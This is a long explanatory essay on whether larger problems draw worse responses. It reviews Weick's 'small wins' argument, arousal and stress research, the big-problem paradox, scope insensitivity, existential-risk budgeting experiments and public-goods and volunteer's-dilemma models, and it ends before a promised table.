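# Do Larger Problems Get Worse Responses? The Evidence on Scale and Collective Action Against Global Risks

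## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

The scale thesis is the claim that the larger a problem is, the worse people think and act in response to it. If this is true, the problems with the most at stake, including global risks such as pandemics, war between powerful states and advanced AI, would get the worst responses. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist then at Cornell University, gave an influential early statement of the thesis in *Small Wins: Redefining the Scale of Social Problems* (1984).

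Weick started from a common complaint that social science had done little to solve social problems, and put part of the blame on how people define those problems. When people scale a problem up in order to mobilise action, he wrote, "the quality of thought and action declines", because frustration, arousal and helplessness set in. His remedy was to recast the problem as a series of "small wins", modest results that people can achieve. In this form, the thesis is that describing a problem as larger makes people think less well about it, even when its actual size hasn't changed. The 1984 paper does not establish whether governments handle a real pandemic worse than a real local outbreak.

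Weick also attached a condition to his claim. High arousal helps people who already know what to do and have practised it, but it does harm when people don't know what the problem is, or when the right response is complex and new to them. A well-drilled fire crew that works better at a bigger fire is therefore not a counterexample.

Weick's evidence was a review of other people's research on stress and arousal, together with a set of illustrative cases. He ran no experiment that gave some people a large version of a problem and others a small one. The cases are weak as tests of his claim. The Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, had a record of 59 wins and 1 loss against opponents with losing records, and 29 wins and 26 losses against opponents with winning ones. Weick took this as a sign that great teams become great by doing the easy things consistently. But any decent team does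 better against weak opponents, and he gave no other team's record for comparison. Elsewhere he chose successes, such as Alcoholics Anonymous asking its members to stay sober for one day at a time. Such cases suggest that small steps can work, but they don't show that large problems make people think badly. Weick acknowledged some of these limits. He ended by asking whether the explanation needs arousal at all, and admitted that he had simplified by assuming that most people feel intensely about social problems most of the time.

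### Four meanings of scale

"Large" can mean at least four things here, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

Framed size is how large a speaker makes a problem sound, whatever its true size. A road-safety campaign can illustrate drunk driving with one crash or with the national total of crashes, and the danger of any particular drive home is the same either way. The framing may still affect how dangerous the audience thinks drunk driving is. Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* describes research in which people who learned how widespread a problem was tended to think it less dangerous.

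Stakes are the harm a problem would do if nobody handled it. An asteroid on course to wipe out humanity has the highest stakes there are.

The number of actors is how many people, firms or states must contribute or hold back. Eradicating smallpox required every country to cooperate, because the virus could spread again from any place that failed to contain it.

Complexity is the number of interacting parts and possible disturbances that a response must deal with. In one of Weick's examples, a city builds a wide new road to relieve congestion, travellers switch to it from public transport, and it soon becomes as crowded as the old one.

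These can easily vary independently. The economist Scott Barrett used the asteroid to show this in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article for the magazine Resources. Suppose the impact is 25 years away and would almost certainly cause extinction. One successful deflection would be enough, and a single country would find it worth paying the full cost. The stakes are extremely high, but only one actor is needed. A town's traffic problem has modest stakes, and one council may have all the authority it needs, but each fix changes how people travel and so partly undoes itself. Framed size can double overnight because of a headline, even if nothing else changes.

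Weick's own paper conflates two of the meanings. His thesis is about framed size, but his opening descriptions of hunger, crime, heart disease, traffic and pollution are all of vicious circles, in which a remedy worsens the problem it was meant to solve. They hardly mention how many people suffer. A reader who finds them paralysing might be reacting to how serious the problems are or to how tangled their causes are, and the paper gives no way to tell which.

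### Public goods and free riding

The number of actors matters so much because many responses to global risks are public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. The political scientist Kerry Whiteside uses the classic example of a lighthouse in a 2009 review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* The light that guides one ship is still there for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from a ship whose owner never paid. Because no one can be excluded, actors can free ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. A national government can get round this by taxing everyone, but no world government exists to tax states.

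Suppose that each of 100 countries can spend $1 billion on a measure that brings every country $100 million of benefit. Each measure yields a total of $10 billion, ten times its cost. But the country that pays for it gets back only $100 million, so it does better by leaving the spending to others. If every country does this, none pays, and each misses the net gain of $9 billion it would have had if all had paid.

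If the stakes rise so that each measure brings every country $2 billion, every country will pay for its own measure even if no other country does anything. In this toy case, higher stakes end the free riding that the number of actors made possible, so the two meanings of "large", higher stakes and more actors, have opposite effects on the response. Barrett's asteroid example works the same way.

The response to a global risk also depends on how individual efforts combine. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with sorting public goods on this basis in the early 1980s. Asteroid defence is a best-shot problem, in which the single best effort decides the result. Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate-effort problem, in which the sum of all efforts counts, and economic theory predicts that voluntary contributors will supply too little.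 Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, in which the weakest effort anywhere decided the result. It succeeded even though it needed more countries than any climate treaty has yet bound to deep cuts, so having more actors does not always make the response worse. Barrett's Resources article explains that eradication succeeded because each country gained by doing its part as long as all the others did theirs, which is not true of cutting emissions.

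### What counts as a worse response?

A response can be bad because people decided badly, or because things turned out badly. The two are easy to confuse, as Baron and Hershey (1988) found in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one account, a doctor goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. A replication with 692 online participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the bias.

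If people rate the thinking behind a decision lower because it ended in disaster, the worst pandemics and wars will seem to have had the stupidest decision-makers, even if their thinking was no worse than usual. A fair test of the scale thesis therefore has to score the decision process separately from the outcome.

Political scientists have tested whether better decision procedures go with better outcomes. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) looked for seven symptoms of defective procedure in US presidents' handling of 19 crises, and found that better procedure went with better outcomes. A critic replied that its sources for the Cuban missile crisis were incomplete. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) also found a link, using case histories to code the process in 31 cases and a separate survey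 of 21 experts to score the outcomes. Outcomes are therefore some evidence of the quality of decisions, though probably weaker evidence than these studies imply, because the people who write case histories usually know the outcome.

Whether a response counts as worse also depends on the standard of comparison. Absolute quality is how good a response is in itself, and relative quality is how good it is compared with what the problem requires. The response gap is the difference between what the problem requires and what people supply. If the requirement rises from 100 units to 200 while supply rises from 80 to 120, the response improves by half in absolute terms, but the gap grows from 20 to 80.

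Something very similar happened to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps a public database of software security flaws. Its analysts add details to the entries, such as how severe each flaw is. NIST (2026) reported that they did this for nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But they were still falling behind, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) recounts the two-year struggle that ended in April 2026, when the agency gave up trying to analyse every flaw.

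A gap can also widen without any such improvement. The World Health Organization (WHO) put malaria spending in 2024 at $3.9 billion, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. A WHO official quoted in Premium Times' *WHO, Africa CDC warn of widening malaria funding gap in Africa* (2026) said the gap had grown from $2.6 billion in 2019 to $5.4 billion in 2024. Global funding had levelled off over the decade, so most of that growth must have come from a rising target. Experts set that target in a strategy document, and a different estimate of the funding needed would give a different gap.

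The raw gap is also a weak measure because it can widen even when the response keeps pace with the problem. If the requirement doubles from 100 to 200 and supply doubles from 50 to 100, the gap doubles too, although people meet half the need in both years. Comparing the growth rates of requirement and supply helps show whether the response is keeping pace.

### Response elasticity

Response elasticity is the percentage rise in effort that goes with a one per cent rise in harm. For large changes, with effort going from E₁ to E₂ while harm goes from H₁ to H₂, the formula uses logarithms:

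$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(E_2/E_1)}{\ln(H_2/H_1)}$$

If one epidemic threatens 1,000 times as much harm as another and draws 30 times as much effort, the elasticity is ln 30 / ln 1,000, or 3.40 / 6.91, which is about 0.49. Each tenfold rise in harm then brings roughly a threefold rise in effort. The larger epidemic gets 30/1,000, or 3%, as much effort per unit of harm as the smaller one.

An elasticity of 1 means that effort grows in proportion to harm. Between 0 and 1, effort grows, but effort per unit of harm falls. Below 0, people put less total effort into larger problems. Weick's wording, in which quality declines, is closest to this last case, though effort is only a rough proxy for quality. People who complain that the world neglects its largest risks usually need only the weaker claim that the elasticity is below 1.

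Even a drop to 3% does not prove a worse response, because some solutions take the same effort however many people they protect. Deflecting an asteroid of a given size takes the same mission whether it is heading for a small town or a capital city, so thirty times the effort would be far more than the larger threat required. Other needs, such as vaccine doses, rise with the number of people who need protection, and a drop to 3% would then be disastrous. It is therefore more useful to compare the growth in actual effort with the growth in *required* effort. If required effort grows with the square root of harm, a 1,000-fold rise in harm calls for about 32 times the effort, and a 30-fold increase falls only 5% short. Very few discussions of neglected risks estimate how required effort grows, and without that estimate an elasticity of 0.49 is hard to interpret.

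It is also hard to measure, because H in the formula should be the harm that would follow if nobody acted, while the historical record contains the harm that occurred after people acted. A disease that doctors have nearly suppressed, for example, has high spending per death, which makes the response to small problems look generous.

### Three obstacles to inference

Suppose a historian ranks past problems by size and finds that governments handled the largest ones worst. At least three things could produce that pattern even if the scale thesis were false.

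Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turn out well, so large threats that somebody dealt with tend to be forgotten. This is a selection effect, a false pattern that arises because some cases are left out.

Problems grow when people handle them badly. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that a catastrophe becomes global only if it gets past the efforts to stop it or has too much momentum for anyone to stop. A list of global catastrophes therefore consists largely of cases where the response failed, and that failure may be why they became so large.

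Large problems may simply be harder to solve. A government could think just as carefully about climate change as about a polluted river and still achieve less, because it needs other countries to join in and keep their promises.

Experiments can avoid all three obstacles because the researcher decides who gets the large version of a problem and who gets the small one. This works well for framed size. It works tolerably for the number of actors and for complexity, if a few dozen people doing a laboratory task are an acceptable stand-in for states and treaties. Researchers cannot randomly assign stakes as large as those of a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, so evidence on their effects has to come from comparing countries and from history, where all three obstacles apply.

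## Do people think worse about a problem when it looks bigger?

Framed size is the easiest of the four meanings of scale to test by experiment. Weick explained step by step how he thought framing a problem as large causes harm. He ran no experiment, but other researchers have since examined several of the steps.

### Weick's mechanism

Weick's account starts with bounded rationality, the idea that people have too little attention, memory and time to think through everything that bears on a choice. In one of his examples, a city that spends more on policing has less left for schools and job training, which leads to more poverty and then to more crime. Most people who hear this cannot keep all the links in mind, so they fall back on mental shortcuts.

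The next step is that calling a problem serious raises people's arousal, their level of bodily and mental activation, which runs from drowsiness to panic. Weick concluded from the research of his day that highly aroused people notice less and fall back on what they learned first. They lose their newest skills, which tend to fit current conditions best, and they mistake new situations for familiar ones. On this account, an official trained for floods might treat a chemical spill like a flood and order sandbags.

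For the last step, helplessness, Weick drew on the psychologist Joseph McGrath's theory that people feel stress when a task seems to exceed their abilities and ignoring it would have bad consequences. The stress is worst when they can't tell whether they will succeed. Weick accepted the implication that people who think a problem is hopeless feel little stress, while people who begin to believe they could make a difference feel more, and so think less well just as they become keen to act. Making a problem sound bigger could therefore raise or lower stress, depending on how capable the listener feels. Weick also allowed that people who feel powerless may suffer from too little arousal and stop trying.

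That flexibility makes the theory hard to test. If people respond badly to a large problem, a defender of the theory can blame either too much arousal or too little, and both explanations fit unless someone measures arousal separately. Weick doubted whether he needed arousal in the account, because a simpler explanation was possible. Someone who decides that curing cancer is out of reach, and works on making dying patients comfortable instead, may have calmly judged what is feasible. He kept arousal because he thought people argue about social problems in emotionally charged conditions.

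### How good is the Yerkes–Dodson law?

Weick supported the arousal step mainly with the Yerkes–Dodson law. It holds that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then gets worse, and that this point comes at a lower level of arousal on harder tasks. His condition that alarm does harm when the right response is complex or new is based on this effect of difficulty.

The law goes back to an experiment on 40 mice. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) trained the mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it went three days without a mistake. The researchers varied the strength of the shock and the difficulty of the task, which was harder when the boxes were closer in brightness. They expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until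 the shocks became harmful. This held only for the easy task, on which the mice learned fastest at 420 units, the strongest shock. They learned fastest at about 300 units on the medium task and at 195 on the hard one.

The pattern fits Weick's argument, but the evidence is thin. Only two mice received each strength of shock on the hard task. The experiment measured how fast the mice learned a simple habit and did not measure arousal. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, reviewed the evidence for the law as a guide to managing stress at work and concluded that it has no empirical basis. Nebel, in *Yerkes-Dodson*, points out that the law is close to unfalsifiable. If performance only falls as stress rises, a defender can say that the experiment began past the peak, and if performance doesn't change, that everyone was already at the peak. She also reports that follow-up experiments on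 chicks and kittens did not find the downturn. However, she wrongly says that the original experiment used 12 mice and found a single inverted U, so her summary of the follow-ups may also be unreliable.

Newer findings are mixed. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice performed best at moderate arousal, measured by pupil size. *Daily arousal variation has little effect on sustained attention performance* tests whether people's attention likewise peaks at a moderate level of sleepiness, and reports little effect.

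Weick's argument doesn't need the curve if stress simply makes people think less flexibly, and there is better evidence for that. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, summarises a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) by Shields and colleagues, which found that acute stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Dang disputes how they classified some of the tasks, but only tasks that measured self-restraint. Stress doesn't damage every kind of decision, though. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 studies and found no consistent tendency for stressed people to prefer smaller, earlier payments. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes another meta-analysis, which found that stress harmed decisions only when chasing rewards and taking risks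 was a bad strategy.

So Weick was probably right that stress makes it harder to find new approaches, but these studies did not test whether describing a problem as large causes stress. Laboratory stress usually comes from something that happens to the participant, such as giving a speech to unfriendly judges. Reading that a problem affects millions of people is much milder and may even be reassuring.

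### The big-problem paradox

In *The Bigger the Problem the Littler* (2024), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler, Luiza Tanoue Troncoso Peres and Ayelet Fishbach found that people who learned how common a problem was judged it less harmful. They ran 15 studies with 2,636 participants in all, and call the effect the big-problem paradox.

In most of the studies, the same people answered twice. For example, more than 300 Chicago residents read about one local hazard, such as a building that broke a safety code, and rated how likely it was to cause harm. Their ratings fell after they learned how common the hazard was in the city (over 10,000 buildings, in this case). Kellogg Insight reports the same result for about 120 employees at a pharmaceutical conference, who judged the danger of a patient not taking medication as prescribed.

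The paper's supplement gives fuller figures for two more studies. In one, 50 women estimated the chance that a woman with a mutation in the BRCA gene would develop breast cancer. Their average estimate fell from 54% to 47% after they read that over 300,000 American women have such a mutation. This was a drop of 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47), close to the 0.5 that researchers conventionally call a medium effect. The researchers put the true risk at up to 80%, so the information made the women's average estimate less accurate.

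Asking people the same question twice may hint that they should change their answer. The other study in the supplement avoids this by asking each of 203 people only once about a child with lead poisoning. Those who read that about 1.2 million American children have lead poisoning put the likelihood of severe symptoms at 46 out of 100, compared with 58 among those who didn't read this (d = 0.44). That number is less than 2% of American children, though it sounds huge.

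The researchers attribute this to optimism. People tend to assume that the world is fairly safe, and that someone would already have dealt with a widespread problem if it were really dangerous. In a study about a suburban family with chemicals in its tap water, participants who learned that the chemicals were common became more confident that the family would stay healthy and that the government had checked the water.

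If optimism is the cause, the effect should shrink when people have less faith that anyone is looking after the victims. The researchers tested this by moving the family to a poor neighbourhood. Kellogg Insight reports that the effect weakened but remained, while Chicago Booth's *the big problem paradox* reports that participants no longer thought common contaminants were less harmful. Both accounts come from the researchers' own universities. The study had just over 100 participants, divided between the two neighbourhoods, which was probably too few to distinguish a weak effect from none.

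Another reason for caution is that all 15 studies came out as predicted, which is suspicious with samples this small. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all 15 would succeed only about once in 28 tries, or about once in five if the chance were 90%. The researchers registered most of their plans in advance, but on two websites and with no list tying the plans to the project, so outsiders can't tell whether other studies failed and went unreported.

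The participants also may not always have been making a mistake. Someone who knows roughly how many people die in drunk-driving crashes each month, and then learns that far more people drive drunk than they had thought, should conclude that each drive is less dangerous. The BRCA study is more convincing evidence of error because the researchers could compare the answers with a medical figure.

The paradox's implications for the scale thesis depend on the difference between harm per case and total harm. Participants rated single cases. In the lead study, their ratings fell by a fifth, but someone who rates the harm per child a fifth lower after learning that a million more children are affected should still judge the whole problem to be far larger. The results about helping are more worrying. People who read that over 9 million American adults have chest pain each year felt less motivated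 to get urgent care for a friend who had it. When two girls needed surgery and there was only enough money for one, participants preferred to help the girl with the rarer condition.

Weick feared that large numbers would alarm people so much that they couldn't think. The paradox is also bad news for campaigners who rely on such numbers, but for nearly the opposite reason, because the numbers in these studies made people less alarmed.

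### Scope insensitivity and psychic numbing

Other researchers have studied how much people would give to solve a problem as it grows. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for what people will pay to rise far less than the good the payment would do. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) used this and other findings from psychology to argue that people are badly equipped to judge threats to humanity.

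In the best-known survey, separate groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered $80 on average for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The response elasticity from the smallest number to the largest is about 0.02. Yudkowsky also describes a study in which separate groups of business students said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance on a trip to Thailand. They offered $17.19 on average for cover on the flight home, but only $7.44 for cover on the entire trip, including that flight. Each group saw only one version, so no one knowingly offered more money for less cover.

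A survey about drinking water gives an example with human lives. Chlorinating water creates chemicals called trihalomethanes, which cause a small number of cancers. When the survey raised the number of lives at risk 600-fold, the average amount people would pay to remove the risk rose about fourfold. The elasticity is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 600} = \frac{1.39}{6.40} \approx 0.22$$

Each time deaths rose tenfold, people offered to pay only about 1.7 times as much, and people facing the largest risk offered less than 1% as much per life as people facing the smallest.

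Survey respondents said what removing the risk was worth, and economists expect that value to be nearly proportional to the risk when the risk is small and the payment takes little of a household's income. An elasticity of 0.22 is far too low by that standard. An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable when a larger problem doesn't need proportionally more effort, but that is a weak justification here because the question was about value. Part of the reason for the low figure may be that most people have no feel for risks this small. One estimate put deaths from these chemicals at between 2 and 100 a year in the whole United States. Respondents may have named whatever sum seemed right for cleaner water.

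The psychologist Paul Slovic and others offer an explanation based more on emotion, called psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. On this view, the first death moves people far more than the thousandth, just as one candle makes a great difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. People's feelings also seem to depend more on proportions than on totals. In one of Slovic's experiments, a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives won more support than one that would save 150 lives.

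Writers on numbing often cite the identifiable-victim effect, the finding that people give more to one named person than to a crowd. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, donated $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa donated $1.14. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), they found no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found a very small effect, with a correlation of about 0.05.

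The failure is only weak evidence against scope insensitivity, because the experiment didn't isolate the effect of scale. Rokia's story differs from the statistics in having a name, an age and a plot, as well as in the number of victims. The bird and water surveys changed only the numbers. Numbing may still be the wrong explanation for their results, since people who have no idea what a bird is worth would give similar answers whatever the number, even if emotion played no part.

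Yudkowsky also discusses how the largest problems can fail to look large. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When engineers build a dam, the small floods stop and people take fewer precautions, so the rare flood that gets past the dam does so much more damage that average yearly losses go up. Yudkowsky suggests that people likewise underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has lived through it. This is an extrapolation, but it doesn't depend on arousal or numbing.

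### Dividing a budget between existential risks

The studies described so far tested how people value a problem. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested whether people can decide well between several enormous problems. Participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks, each of which could wipe out humanity. For each risk, they learned the chance of disaster and how far spending would reduce it. They had to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen.

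Humanity has to survive every risk, so the chances of surviving them multiply. Suppose the chance of surviving one risk is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, which gives 1.6% overall. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% sounds much better, but brings it to only 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The overall gain depends on the proportional improvement, and it is easier to more than double a small number.

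In general, let *s* be the chance of surviving a risk with no spending, *a* the amount that spending the whole budget on it would add, and *v* the share of the budget that it gets. The overall chance of survival is

$$S = \prod_i (s_i + a_i v_i)$$

The best allocation depends on the ratio *c* = *s*/*a*, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. It is low when a risk is likely to kill everyone and money would help a lot. A little extra money for a risk raises *S* in proportion to 1/(*c* + *v*), so the director should start with the lowest *c* and keep spending on that risk until *c* + *v* equals the complacency of the next one. From then on the two share the money equally, and so on until it runs out. A made-up example shows how uneven the result can be:

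| Risk | Chance of survival with no spending | Gain from the whole budget | Complacency | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50 points | 0.6 | 70% |
| B | 40% | 40 points | 1.0 | 30% |
| C | 80% | 10 points | 8.0 | 0% |

This allocation gives a 27% chance of surviving all three. Splitting the money equally gives 21%, and spending nothing gives just under 10%.

Elga and colleagues recruited 3,603 Americans online and analysed the responses of the 2,072 who passed a comprehension check. People spread the money too evenly across the three risks. In the first experiment, the evenness of their allocations averaged 1.03, on a scale where 0 means putting everything on one risk and 1.10 means splitting it equally among all three. The best allocations averaged 0.83.

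People also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers measured this by fitting a simple rule with one weight for the baseline chance of survival and another for how much money would help. Compared with the best allocations, participants gave about 80% as much weight to how much money would help, but only 27% as much to the baseline chance of survival.

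However, participants were right to put more money where it would do more good. They also avoided the mistake of simply adding up the chances, which would have led them to spend everything on the risk where money helped most. In the first experiment, their average allocations correlated at 0.74 with the best ones.

A second experiment tested whether better explanations would help. One group saw the problem described in terms of survival instead of disaster. Another group saw the same description plus the number by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which should have made the comparison much easier. Neither group did better. The multipliers seem to have confused people, because 59% of the group that saw them failed the check, compared with about a third of the others.

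These results show that people find it hard to divide a budget between existential risks, but they don't show that the size of the risks causes the difficulty. Dividing a budget between three machine parts that all have to work is the same mathematical problem, and the experiment had no comparison group that faced a problem like this. Elga and colleagues attribute the difficulty to goals that combine by multiplication. In their experiment, each dollar also did as much good as the last. In real life the first million usually does more than the hundredth, so an even split may be much less of a mistake.

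### From survey answers to governments

Almost all of these participants were ordinary members of the public. Elga and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions about how societies should act. Expertise may not help much, since pharmaceutical employees also showed the big-problem paradox, but governments differ from survey respondents in other ways too.

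Governments can write the problem down and calculate. A spreadsheet finds the best allocation in the Elga task in under a second. When US agencies assess a new safety rule, they commonly put a fixed money value on each death it would prevent and multiply by the number of deaths. The calculated benefit therefore rises in proportion to the number of deaths prevented, an elasticity of 1, however numb the officials feel. Governments can also act on a law even if the numbers move no one. In 1979 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a legal limit on trihalomethanes in drinking water under the Safe Drinking Water Act, even though the estimated death toll was tiny by national standards.

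Voters' biases can still influence policy, because elected politicians pass laws and set agencies' budgets. If the public feels little difference between a thousand deaths and a million, politicians have little reason to spend more to prevent the million. Surveys of willingness to pay can't measure how strongly this affects actual budgets.

A president in a nuclear crisis is under far more stress than someone filling in an online form, so Weick's mechanism might be stronger there than in the experiments. A state can also judge a problem well and still free ride on the efforts of others.

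## Does a problem shared by more people get less effort?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that a problem shared by more people gets less effort. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, who tested the argument in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), quote his conclusion: "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest".

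Olson thought that small groups had two advantages. One member may gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. If a factory and three cottages stand beside a river that floods, the factory's owner may build the whole flood wall to protect the machines. Members of a small group also know one another, so they can reward people who help and shame people who don't. In a large group, each contribution makes so little difference that nobody notices it. Olson expected this to discourage even unselfish people. He compared someone who contributes anyway to a man fighting a flood with a pail, whom others would consider a crank.

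The standard objection is that a larger group doesn't always reduce what each member gains. Suppose firms lobby for a $1 million subsidy to be split equally among them. With 10 firms, each gets $100,000, but with 1,000 firms, each gets only $1,000 and has much less reason to pay for a lobbyist. By contrast, an early warning about a new virus is worth as much to a country when 200 countries receive it as when 10 do. A country that pays for part of a warning system therefore gets the same value for its money however many others benefit.

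Even without dilution, Olson was right that larger groups can fall further short of the best outcome. Suppose each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to every member. That dollar creates $2 of benefit in a group of four and $20 in a group of 40. If people contribute the same share of their money in both groups, each dollar they withhold costs the small group a net $1 and the large group a net $19. The response gap per person is therefore much bigger in the large group, even though nobody makes less effort.

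### Experiments on contributions

Economists test Olson's argument with the public-goods game. Each of *N* players gets an amount of money *z* and chooses how much of it, *g*, to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays α units to every player, including those who gave nothing. Player *i* therefore ends up with

$$\pi_i = (z - g_i) + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j$$

The researchers set α below 1, so a selfish player gives nothing, and above 1/*N*, so the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. To test the effect of numbers without dilution, they add players and keep α fixed. To test dilution, they reduce α as the group grows, so that each unit in the pot creates the same total benefit.

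*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) reports both kinds of test, run online. In the first, 128 Americans played once in groups of four or 40, with α fixed at 0.5, and people in the larger groups contributed more. In the second, 153 people could each pay 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents, which the other players would share. People in groups of 11 cooperated less than people in pairs. Both results fit the dilution objection, but the evidence for the second is much weaker (p = 0.04 versus p = 0.0002).

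Earlier experiments had similar results. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 and found that the larger groups did worse only when α was lower. Ten people is still a small group, so *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested groups of 40 and 100. It reported 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom played for extra course credit and made one decision every few days. Each student had 50 tokens in each of 10 rounds.

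When α was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When α was 0.75, group size made no clear difference. The groups of 100 gave about 30–40% of their tokens. This understates how willing they were to give, because students who forgot to log on were counted as giving nothing. By the later rounds, 35–45% of students in these groups were missing. Course credit doesn't explain the result, since three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more.

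Isaac and colleagues suggest that people respond to how much the group stands to gain. When α is 0.30, full cooperation would raise each person's earnings by 10 cents a round in a group of four and by $14.50 in a group of 100. Giving is also less risky in a large group. To break even after giving one token, a person needs the other members to give an average of 0.78 tokens each in a group of four, but only about 0.02 each in a group of 100.

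The advantage of large groups disappeared when α fell far enough. Groups of 40 with α at 0.03 gave about as little as groups of four with α at 0.30. In both cases, each token created 1.2 tokens of total benefit.

Weimann and colleagues then tested even lower returns by linking laboratories at four German universities. Participants had €1.20 in each of ten rounds, and eight groups played each version of the game. The table gives the average share of their money that they contributed:

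| Return to each person per euro (α) | 20 people | 30 people | 40 people | 60 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | – | – | – | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| 4 cents | – | 10.3% | 15.5% | 20.2% | 22.8% |
| 6 cents | 12.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 26.0% | – |
| 12 cents | – | 25.6% | 30.6% | – | – |

With α fixed, contributions usually rose with group size. At 4 cents, people in groups of 100 gave more than twice as much as people in groups of 30. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups. They stress that people in groups of 100 at 4 cents gave almost as much as people in groups of eight at 25 cents, who gave 26.9% on average.

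That comparison favours the large groups, because each euro created about €4 of total benefit for them and only €2 for the groups of eight. A fairer test of dilution compares the groups of eight with the groups of 100 at 2 cents, where a euro also created €2. The groups of 100 gave only half as much. But dilution didn't always reduce giving. A euro created €1.20 in the groups of 20 at 6 cents, 30 at 4 cents and 60 at 2 cents, and all three gave between 10% and 12%.

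Weimann and colleagues think that people cooperate when the benefit of cooperating is obvious, and that the difference between α and 1/*N* is a good measure of how obvious it is. If they are right, Olson may be closer to the truth for whole nations. If a million people share a total benefit of €2 per euro, α and 1/*N* are both almost zero, so their difference is too. The equation that best fits the data then predicts contributions of about 9%, a third of what the groups of eight gave. No experiment has come close to testing this, since even a return of 2 cents per euro is far more than one citizen gets from cutting emissions.

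In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) had the same people play in groups of between five and 40. The benefit of cooperation stopped growing once 10 people had cooperated, or 20 in another version. Of 200 volunteers, 107 completed all eight sessions. The odds that a person cooperated were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of five. About half never cooperated, and just under a tenth always did.

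This evidence is weaker than it looks because everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, over about four months, so people may have grown less generous with time. They didn't learn the results until the end, so disappointment with the other players can't explain such a decline, but boredom could. Cooperation also kept rising in groups too large for extra cooperators to add anything, which is odd. An earlier experiment by Capraro and Barcelo, which used different people for each group size, found that cooperation peaked in groups of 15.

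Barcelo and Capraro also cite Jennifer Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 public-goods experiments, which found that group size had a modest positive effect on contributions, significant only at the 10% level. At least among strangers playing for small sums, then, larger numbers alone don't seem to reduce contributions, though dilution sometimes does.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models problems that need only one person to act. Each of *N* people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer at a cost *c*. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody does, everyone gets nothing. For example, every driver who passes a broken traffic light would benefit if someone reported it, but would rather someone else did.

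Someone who was sure that nobody else would act would volunteer, and someone who was sure that another person would act would not. If everyone follows the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each person to volunteer with some probability. Let *q* be the chance that a given person holds back. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Holding back yields *b* unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). People will leave their choice to chance only if the two options are equally good:

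$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{N-1}), \quad\text{so}\quad q^{N-1} = \frac{c}{b}$$

The chance that all *N* people hold back is then

$$q^N = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

The table shows what this predicts when the benefit is 5 times the cost and when it is 50 times the cost:

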